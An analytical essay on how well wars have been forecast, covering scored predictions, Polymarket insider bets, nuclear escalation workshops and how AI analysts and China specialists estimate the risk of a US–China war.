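Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best-known war that was successfully forecast. American officials had warned of it publicly since late 2021, while French intelligence doubted that Moscow would accept the consequences. FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey* says Metaculus forecasters "correctly predicted" the outbreak. That phrase could describe a forecast of 55% the night before or 90% a month earlier, and the second would deserve much more credit.

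Share prices give a rough estimate of how likely investors thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine was on the evening before it began. Moscow's main index fell by a third on the day of the invasion. If the invasion halved the value of Russian shares compared with peace, investors had put its chance at about 50%. The implied chance is 25% if the invasion cut their value by 40%, and 67% if it cut their value by 60%. Although Russia had massed well over 100,000 troops and the US government was saying an attack was imminent, many investors apparently still weren't convinced.

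The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was harder to foresee. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and India attacked targets in Pakistan 15 days later. A forecaster at the start of the year would have had to predict both the killings and India's response. India had struck across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016 and 2019, so a base rate from the previous ten years would have given about an 18% chance for 2025. That forecast would have had a poor Brier score of 0.67, but it is hard to see what would have justified a much higher number in January.

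When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, Israel had already been at war with Iran for eight days. Yet one Polymarket user was able to bet on an American attack that day at odds as low as 1 in 20, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*. The odds were low partly because traders had to name the day, and an attack that is likely within a month can still be unlikely on any particular day. In the same group's sample of 56 Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the average price was 10 cents for an attack on a specified day, 25 cents for one within a period of up to a week and 43 cents for longer periods.

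The larger war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was less surprising. Three months earlier, the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had estimated an even chance of renewed fighting between Iran and Israel in 2026.

There have also been false alarms. General Minihan's gut feeling that the United States would be at war with China in 2025 was wrong. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 39% chance of a deadly clash between China and India before 2024, and Polymarket's price for a blockade of Taiwan by June 2026 peaked at 24%. Neither event happened. The two forecasts were not necessarily mistaken, because events with a 24% or 39% chance usually don't happen, but a forecaster who said 1% both times would have scored much better.

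The most consequential alarm can't be scored because the condition it depended on was never met. In autumn 2022, American intelligence agencies reportedly estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). The estimate apparently prompted a campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. Russia then withdrew from the city before Ukraine could encircle its troops. The estimate may have been far too high, the warnings may have helped, or the danger may have been real and ended with the withdrawal.

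### Scoring the CFR survey for 2026

In Stares, *Conflicts to Watch in 2026*, the Council on Foreign Relations' experts rated eight of the thirty scenarios highly likely, twenty moderately likely and two unlikely. If, as the Council put it, the 28 highly or moderately likely scenarios each had at least a 50% chance, at least 14 should have happened by the end of the year. By early December, ten could be scored with reasonable confidence and two more were close calls.

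| Scenario for 2026 | Rating | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded attacks on cities and infrastructure in the Russia–Ukraine war | High | Happened |
| American strikes in Venezuela | High | Happened |
| Escalation of Sudan's civil war | High | Happened |
| Renewed conflict between Iran and Israel | Moderate | Happened |
| Renewed conflict between Afghanistan and Pakistan | Moderate | Happened |
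| Growing insurgencies in the Sahel | Moderate | Happened |
| Worse insecurity in northeastern Nigeria | Moderate | Happened |
| Severe crisis over Taiwan | Moderate | Did not happen |
| Armed confrontation after a North Korean nuclear test | Moderate | Did not happen |
| Armed confrontation in the South China Sea | Low | Did not happen |
| Armed clashes between Russia and NATO countries | Moderate | Arguable |
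| Houthi attacks that lead to retaliation and a worse crisis in Yemen | Moderate | Arguable |

American forces attacked Venezuela in January and captured its president. International Crisis Group's *CrisisWatch February 2026* (2026) records the attack on Iran and major fighting between Pakistan and Afghanistan. In early November, Russia carried out what Ukraine called the year's largest attack on its energy system, according to Vigil Consilium's *Global weekly brief* (2026). CounterVortex reports that drones have become the leading cause of civilian deaths in Sudan, and Channel Africa's *Rising instability in Mali, Nigeria flagged as global conflict risks mount* covers the insurgencies in those two countries. The Global Armed Conflicts Map's *World Conflict Map* (2026), which uses Uppsala's counts, shows no deaths in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea in the year to September and doesn't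 include Korea among its 29 theatres of conflict.

The two borderline cases depend on how the scenarios are worded. Vigil Consilium reports that on one November night, drones crossed three Baltic states and allied fighters fired twice without shooting any down. The following week, Poland said that three Russian objects had entered its airspace, and none was shot down. Whether these incidents count as "armed clashes" is a matter of judgment. In Yemen, heavy fighting broke out between the Houthis and government troops on 3 September, according to Karim (2026) in *Escalating Violence, Displacement, and Access Constraints Mount for Yemen's Children*. But CFR's scenario gave Houthi attacks on Israel or on shipping as the cause.

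It is harder to tell whether the other 18 scenarios happened. In many of them, something "grows" or "intensifies", or it "destabilizes" a government, and a count of deaths doesn't show whether the deaths had the cause CFR described.

If "high" is read as 75%, "moderate" as 50% and "low" as 15%, the survey has a Brier score of 0.17 on the ten clear cases, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the two-thirds of scenarios rated "moderate" can't score better or worse than that. Even if all eight "high" scenarios came true and neither "low" scenario did, the score for all thirty would be 0.18.

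Four of the seven hits were wars already in progress, and two were fighting from 2025 that resumed. Only the attack on Venezuela was new, and when CFR ran its survey the United States was already sinking boats in the Caribbean and had a carrier group on the way. The survey did worse on scenarios that could have set great powers against each other. The Taiwan crisis didn't happen, and the Russia–NATO clashes happened only on a generous reading. The survey is therefore useful for judging which wars will continue or resume, but much less useful for judging whether a long peace will end.

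### The bets that won half the time

*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) found that large longshot bets on military and defence contracts won 51.8% of the time, a widely repeated figure. Such bets won 14% of the time across all of Polymarket and 23.5% on elections. The paper covers every contract settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defines a longshot as at least $2,500 that one account spends within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, these bets should win at most 35% of the time.

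The timing of the bets strengthens the suspicion that some of these traders had inside information. In the last 12 hours before military contracts closed, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods, although many of these contracts closed early because the event had happened. Before the American strike on Iran in June 2025, traders placed 19 longshot bets on contracts that paid out if the strike came by the Saturday, Sunday or Monday. All 19 bets won, and the eight accounts behind them made $1.8 million.

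But the 52% counts each bet separately, even when many are on the same event. Those 19 wins came from a single attack, so a few widely leaked operations could produce much of the result. The winners also aren't independent, because other traders watch the public record of transactions and copy accounts that seem to have inside information. The researchers accept that longshots can also win because of luck or mispricing.

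A follow-up by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, identified 152 accounts as the most likely insiders. These accounts bet on only one or two types of market, won at least 75% of their longshot bets and earned an average return of 132%. The return is weak evidence of insider trading because the researchers selected the accounts for winning. Stronger evidence is that over half the accounts placed their first longshot bet within two days of joining, which was not a selection criterion.

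Insiders make prices more accurate, but very late. Suppose a contract on a strike trades at 10 cents for two months, and leaks push it to 60 cents for the last 12 hours before the attack. The average Brier score over the contract's life improves only from 0.810 to 0.805. The researchers suggest that even people who know of a plan early may wait to trade, because leaders can cancel it at the last minute.

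Probably no one has yet decided to start a war between the United States and China before 2035, so insiders have no decision to leak. An insider could improve forecasts in the final days before an attack, but a large invasion force would already be visible from space by then. A leak might also make the forecast wrong, if the attacker saw the market price jump and postponed the operation.

### Why it would take 113 years to check

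Two analysts disagree about the yearly risk of great-power war. One says 1% and the other says 3%, which over 20 years means an 18% or a 46% chance of war. Each year of peace is slightly more likely if the risk is 1%, by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. After T peaceful years the evidence favours the lower estimate by

(0.99 / 0.97)^T

Peace would have to last about 113 years (ln(10) / ln(0.99/0.97)) to favor a forecast of 1% annual risk over one of 3% by ten to one, a common standard for strong evidence. After ten years of peace, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.

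A war wouldn't settle the argument either. If one broke out in the tenth year, the evidence would favour the 3% estimate by only about 2.5 to 1. Both analysts had said that war was possible but unlikely in any given year, and both could still hold that view afterwards.

The wait is shorter if forecasters make the same kind of estimate for many rivalries. With 20 pairs of states, 113 years of observation takes less than six calendar years, assuming that the pairs are independent and share the same risk. A forecaster's record on Kashmir, the Gulf or the Korean peninsula can therefore support their forecast for the Taiwan Strait. The record shows whether events they give a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time, but not whether their judgement is reliable for two nuclear-armed great powers, or after AGI arrives.

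### Can anyone forecast nuclear escalation?

The Carnegie Endowment tested how far forecasters and specialists agree on what would follow the first deaths in a crisis. In 2024 it held three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 participants in all. Each workshop covered four imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would lead to each of five outcomes: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

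For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold, all-out nuclear war, differed by 20 orders of magnitude. One participant's numbers implied a chance of about 1 in 11, and another's implied about 1 in 10^21.

Much of this disagreement comes from multiplying five probabilities together. Giving each step a 10% chance produces 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1% produces 1 in 10 billion. The smallest answers probably all mean "never", as the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges. But the participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. They said escalation was very hard to predict, yet the average participant gave a single route a 70–75% chance of being the one that led to all-out war. Participants picked five to eight different routes for each crisis, so most must have been overconfident. Forecasters and subject specialists did not differ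 systematically.

Forecasters learn calibration from feedback, which they cannot get on nuclear war because nobody has fought one since 1945. Nassim Taleb and colleagues criticised the superforecasting programme more broadly in 2022, calling it a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply from Tetlock's side, says the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, not to assess extreme risks. The programme aims to catch real events with few false alarms, whereas Taleb prefers to warn of catastrophe even if that means many false alarms. The reply adds that anyone who chooses how many false alarms to accept is relying on a probability, stated or not. It also concedes that nobody knows how much training improves judgements about very rare events.

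Carnegie concludes that people should keep forecasting. Leaders will act on some view of the odds anyway, as they did over Kherson, and written numbers reveal disagreements that phrases like "a real risk" hide. The paper recommends that forecasters publish ranges and that intelligence agencies show leaders the individual estimates behind a consensus. This is good advice for estimating the chance that a US–China war would go nuclear, which McGuire and Ottinger put at 5%, because the workshops suggest that equally well-informed people could defend figures many times higher or lower.

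### The record on AI

Superforecasters have recently done badly at forecasting AI. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that level by July. Todd's own guess for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. AI reached 94% by September. AI researchers have also been far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in less than two years.

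Forecasts for a single year have been better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were 13 points too low on a computer-use test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. These results don't conflict with the finding about Todd's superforecasters, because different people made these forecasts and over a shorter horizon. But both sets of forecasts include errors in the same direction, and these may not average out.

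Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the chance of war before AGI, since an earlier AGI also leaves less time for a war to happen first. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now, so they may have understood the slow response of institutions better than they understood the technology.

AI systems have also become strong forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in a tournament that summer, a gap that chance could easily explain. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the problems still to solve. Good Judgment notes in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far on a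 leading benchmark tend to have short horizons and cover subjects with plenty of data. Bots could forecast hundreds of rivalries every day and build up a track record much faster than people can. Testing them on past wars is harder, because their training data usually includes accounts of how those wars began.

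## Do AI analysts and China specialists give different estimates, and why?

AI analysts often sound more worried about a war between the US and China than China specialists do. But few of them have given a probability, and the most comparable estimates from the two groups differ little.

One comparison concerns an attack on Taiwan by the end of 2027. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, by a writer on AI, calls a 22% chance of an invasion by then "maybe a bit high". If that means about 15%, with about two years left in the window, the chance is about 8% a year. After the May 2026 summit, the research firm Continuum Economics gave 5–10% for an invasion or full blockade during 2027. Because the firm's figure also covers a blockade, the AI writer may have been slightly more worried about an invasion, but one person's "a bit high" is too vague for a finer comparison.

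Most China specialists give their judgements in words rather than as probabilities. Improve the News quotes Amanda Hsiao, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, as saying that by purging its top generals, Beijing had "effectively set aside the option of an invasion" for at least two years. In ICDS's *Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (2026), Urmas Hõbepappel predicts no attack in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps none in 2029.

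| Source | Event | Period | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Invasion of Taiwan | To the end of 2027 | A bit below 22% |
| Continuum Economics | Invasion or full blockade | 2027 | 5–10% |
| Officials quoted by The Straits Times | Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2028 | Increasingly unlikely |
| Hsiao, quoted by Improve the News | Invasion of Taiwan | Two years from early 2026 | Set aside |
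| Hõbepappel at ICDS | Attack on Taiwan | 2027 and 2028 | No attack |
| Yan Xuetong | Direct US–China war | Until 2035 | Low risk |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | World war over superintelligence | No date | One of five big problems |

Kokotajlo's worry is compatible with everything else in the table, because a specialist can rule out an invasion in 2027 without making any forecast about a crisis over superintelligence in 2032. AI analysts also tend to describe how dangerous the world would be if AI progress exploded, while specialists describe what they expect to happen. Suppose someone thinks such an explosion has a one-in-ten chance and would bring a 30% risk of war. They would put the chance of war following an explosion at only 3%, but could still write a frightening essay about it.

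AI analysts and China specialists disagree mainly about the period from about 2028 to the late 2030s. AI analysts expect AI to reshape the rivalry in those years, whereas specialists mostly explain the risk without it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, named three things that Beijing would almost certainly weigh before using force: its military's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. It didn't list AI, though AI could affect both China's military readiness and whether the United States would intervene.

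### Why most specialists expect Beijing to wait

In *Why China Waits* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Hsiao and Bonnie Glaser, an Asia specialist at the German Marshall Fund, argue that Beijing has reason to wait. It wants to gain Taiwan with as few losses as possible and believes that the likely losses are falling. As China grows stronger, its leaders expect the United States to become less willing to fight and Taiwan more willing to give in, so an early attack would mean greater losses for something they expect to get anyway.

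Beijing can find support for this view. Between October 2023 and November 2025, the share of Taiwanese in their twenties who favoured independence fell from 26.7% to 17.9%. The chair of Taiwan's main opposition party, Cheng Li-wun, met Xi in April 2026 and reaffirmed her party's opposition to independence. President Trump has held off approving about $14 billion of arms for Taiwan, which he described as a "negotiating chip". But Hsiao and Glaser also note that over several decades a growing share of Taiwanese have stopped identifying as Chinese, so Beijing may be too hopeful, and it could lose patience if it realises this.

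Hsiao and Glaser think a major conflict with the United States could cost China trillions of dollars and cause unrest that threatens the regime. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would have a high risk of failure. One US official quoted by The Straits Times compared its difficulty to that of the Normandy landings.

The intelligence office also judged that China's leaders have no fixed timetable for unification. This lowers the chance of a planned attack in any given year but does less to lower the chance of an unplanned crisis. Hsiao and Glaser think Beijing might still use force if Taiwan declared independence, if Washington diplomatically recognized Taiwan, or if Chinese leaders decided that no peaceful route remained.

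Beijing also has options short of war. In *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) imagines a crisis that begins with dozens of Chinese coastguard ships making "routine customs inspections" of merchant vessels. Hsiao and Glaser think that if Taiwan re-elects President Lai Ching-te in January 2028, China might send ships and aircraft within 12 nautical miles of the island, or decide which ships may dock there. Chinese vessels came within 24 nautical miles in late 2025 and early 2026, which Hsiao and Glaser call unprecedented.

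A specialist can therefore expect a serious crisis and still give a low probability of war. Suppose the chance of a quarantine is 30% and the chance of an invasion is 3%. If a quarantine had a 10% chance of leading to fighting between American and Chinese forces, it would add three percentage points to the risk of a US–China war. The invasion would add the same amount if the United States were certain to fight.

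### What the purges change

Xi has removed 43 generals and admirals since July 2023, including 29 senior operational commanders, according to official US figures cited in *The Danger in the Middle* (Wuthnow, 2026). Those removed include two former heads of the command that would run an invasion of Taiwan. Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, thinks the removals will probably weaken China's ability to plan and fight a war for a year or two, which supports Hsiao's judgement.

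Several others also expect a delay. The New York Times' *Xi’s Military Purge May Set Back His Taiwan Ambitions* suggests that Xi will probably need years to bring up younger officers he can trust. In *Xi’s military purges will make him wary of invading Taiwan*, Saunders (2026) argues that promoting officers for loyalty could reduce Xi's confidence in the military. Tsai Wen-hsuan, a political scientist in Taipei, told the Taipei Times (2026) that Xi probably has no plans to act before securing another term in late 2027, so he can accept a weaker military for now.

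But the purges don't rule out every kind of attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *After the Purge* argues that the anti-corruption campaign has barely affected lower-level units, which could still fight for a short time. An invasion would probably last more than a month, but a quarantine or the seizure of a small island could be over sooner.

An unready military also makes leaders less likely to choose war, but it doesn't stop them from fighting when they feel forced to. Hõbepappel points out that China sent troops to Korea in 1950, soon after its civil war, and fought India in 1962, soon after a catastrophic famine. Mao saw an immediate threat both times.

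The motive for the purges is also uncertain. Hõbepappel considers the possibility that Xi dismissed General Zhang Youxia because Zhang thought an early attack infeasible and preferred to be ready by 2035. In TaiwanPlus' *How Xi's PLA Purge Shows His Focus on Taiwan*, Jon Czin of Brookings argues that Xi is intensely focused on having a military prepared for Taiwan. If either explanation is right, the purges delay an attack but make a later one more likely.

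Wuthnow thinks the most dangerous years will be the late 2020s and early 2030s. By then Xi will have better-trained commanders, such as Yang Zhibin, who was deputy head of three regional commands before taking over the one facing Taiwan. They will also have less power to object if Xi becomes too optimistic about a war. Xi's successor will probably have a weaker hold over the military, which gives Xi a reason to act before leaving office.

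Postponing the risk in this way would lower a two-year forecast a lot but a ten-year forecast only slightly. Suppose a forecaster put the risk of an invasion at 4% a year before the purges, which gives about 8% over two years and 33% over ten. After the purges, the forecaster changes it to 1% a year for the first two years, 5% for the next five and 3% for the last three. The two-year risk falls to 2%, but the ten-year risk falls only to about 30%.

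Hsiao's judgement covers only the two years to early 2028, so it does not apply to an AGI transition in the 2030s. She and Glaser also warn that a new military leadership chosen for loyalty may be less willing or able to tell Xi how damaging a war would be.

### Specialists who see more danger

Some specialists think the danger is closer. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued that China might see an opportunity to invade Taiwan in 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Sun thinks fear of American intervention has long deterred Beijing, but the United States now seems indifferent to Taiwan and more interested in its own hemisphere. China had not invaded by early December, but Sun's point about deterrence applies equally to later years.

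In *The Zhang Youxia Purge and Taiwan's Security*, Swanström, Chen and Descamps think the purges have already increased the risk, because experienced officers have left and their replacements may favour assertive plans to prove their loyalty. Saunders expects the same political pressure to make officers more cautious. It isn't yet clear who is right, because Xi has yet to fill most of the vacancies.

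The Washington Times (2026) reports that some China experts consider the US intelligence assessment faulty. *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026) cites an Axios report that some of Trump's advisers also fear a Chinese move against Taiwan within five years. One adviser saw a "much higher likelihood" of this after the May summit, without saying how high, and warned that the American chip supply wouldn't be ready. AI analysts commonly share that fear about chips.

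These disagreements are mainly about Xi's intentions, his generals and American resolve. A specialist can be very worried about war without expecting AGI, and the most alarmed specialists may give higher near-term estimates than many AI analysts.

### Why AI analysts think patience could run out

Hsiao and Glaser's argument depends on Beijing believing that time is on its side. AI analysts think AI could destroy that belief.

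Many AI analysts expect AI to transform the economy soon. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, December 2025) gives a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI agents will be able to join a company like remote workers and complete projects that take people weeks. It also gives a 75% chance that the world economy will double within a four-year period ending before the end of 2040, which would require growth of about 19% a year. If two economies started out equal and one grew at that rate while the other grew at 4%, the first would be about 70% larger after four years. A Chinese leader who expected the United States to be the faster-growing one would have little reason to delay a war.

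A lead in AI might also bring a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues think governments might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining that advantage, as the United States risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

AI analysts can fairly complain that past forecasts lagged behind AI progress. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 leading experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The estimated dates have since moved much earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. That shift is a good reason to distrust a war forecast based on AGI being decades away, but it isn't evidence that governments will fight over AGI.

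The two groups also draw different conclusions from Taiwan's chip industry. The US commerce secretary has called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production to America. Hsiao and Glaser say Beijing expects American support for Taiwan to weaken once the United States makes more of its own chips. By that reasoning, China should wait for the factories to move. But a leader who wanted to slow American AI would have to cut off Taiwan's chips before the factories moved, and so would have a reason to act early.

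Capturing the industry is a weaker motive. The AI author doubts that China would gain much from TSMC's factories, because the company depends heavily for its advantage on engineers who might not cooperate after a war. A blockade or the seizure of an outlying island might work better if the United States agreed to relax its chip controls to end the crisis. The AI author and many China specialists agree that Beijing has good reasons to try coercion before an invasion.

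### Is China racing to AGI?

AI could end Beijing's patience only if Chinese leaders took AGI seriously. The public evidence suggests that they don't yet see it as a race for world dominance. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

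China wants to compete in AI. The US intelligence office says China is accelerating efforts to reduce its dependence on American chips and AI. But a government may want better AI for its factories, armed forces and independence without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. Hsiao and Glaser report that DeepSeek's success strengthened Chinese confidence in eventually closing the gap with the United States. A government that expects to catch up has less reason to start a war over being behind.

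This evidence is limited because public statements may hide what leaders say in private, and beliefs can change quickly. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was "starting to talk about" superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Beijing might respond to what it thinks Washington intends, even if it remains doubtful about AGI.

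### Two analysts with the same baseline

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A China specialist and an AI analyst both put the ordinary risk of a US–China war at 1.5% a year, or 13.9% over ten years. They disagree about the chance of an additional war over AGI, which requires four steps. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | China specialist | AI analyst |
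|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within ten years | 40% | 90% |
| Chinese leaders believe it could be decisive | 30% | 80% |
| A lead in AI brings a military advantage soon | 25% | 60% |
| Leaders go to war over it | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of a war over AGI | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Chance of any US–China war | 14.0% | 21.4% |

The AI analyst thinks a war over AGI is almost 60 times as likely as the specialist does, but the analyst's estimate of the total risk of war is only about one and a half times as high. Both totals consist mostly of the same ordinary risk, so two people can disagree enormously about AI and still give fairly similar forecasts of war.

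The AI analyst and the China specialist would differ more about particular years. If all the extra risk fell within two years of AGI's arrival, the AI analyst would expect the yearly risk of war to rise from 1.5% to about 6.5% in those years.

The AI analyst and the China specialist disagree most about whether leaders would go to war, where the analyst's probability is four times the specialist's. Their probabilities for each of the other three steps differ by a factor of two to three. Different AGI timelines therefore explain less of the gap than people usually argue. If the specialist accepted the analyst's 90% probability of AGI and changed nothing else, the specialist's estimate of the chance of a war over AGI would rise only from 0.15% to 0.34%.

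Each analyst could also defer to the other's expertise. The AI analyst would answer when AGI arrives and whether it brings a military advantage, and the specialist would answer what Chinese leaders believe and whether leaders would fight. Combining these answers gives a 0.8% chance of a war over AGI. The chance of any US–China war is then 14.6%, much closer to the specialist's original total. I think this is a reasonable way to combine the two, but the specialist's knowledge of how leaders behave comes from a world without AGI, and leaders who believed they were about to lose their nuclear deterrent might act differently.

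The Carnegie Endowment's nuclear workshops came close to a joint exercise of this kind, and their forecasters and regional specialists did not differ systematically. But the workshops weren't designed to compare people who expect AGI soon with people who don't. To find the source of this disagreement, an organiser would need to ask both AI analysts and China specialists about each of the four steps as well as the total. With only the totals, 14% and 21% could look like a mild disagreement about China, when the two groups mostly disagree about AI and how leaders would respond to it.
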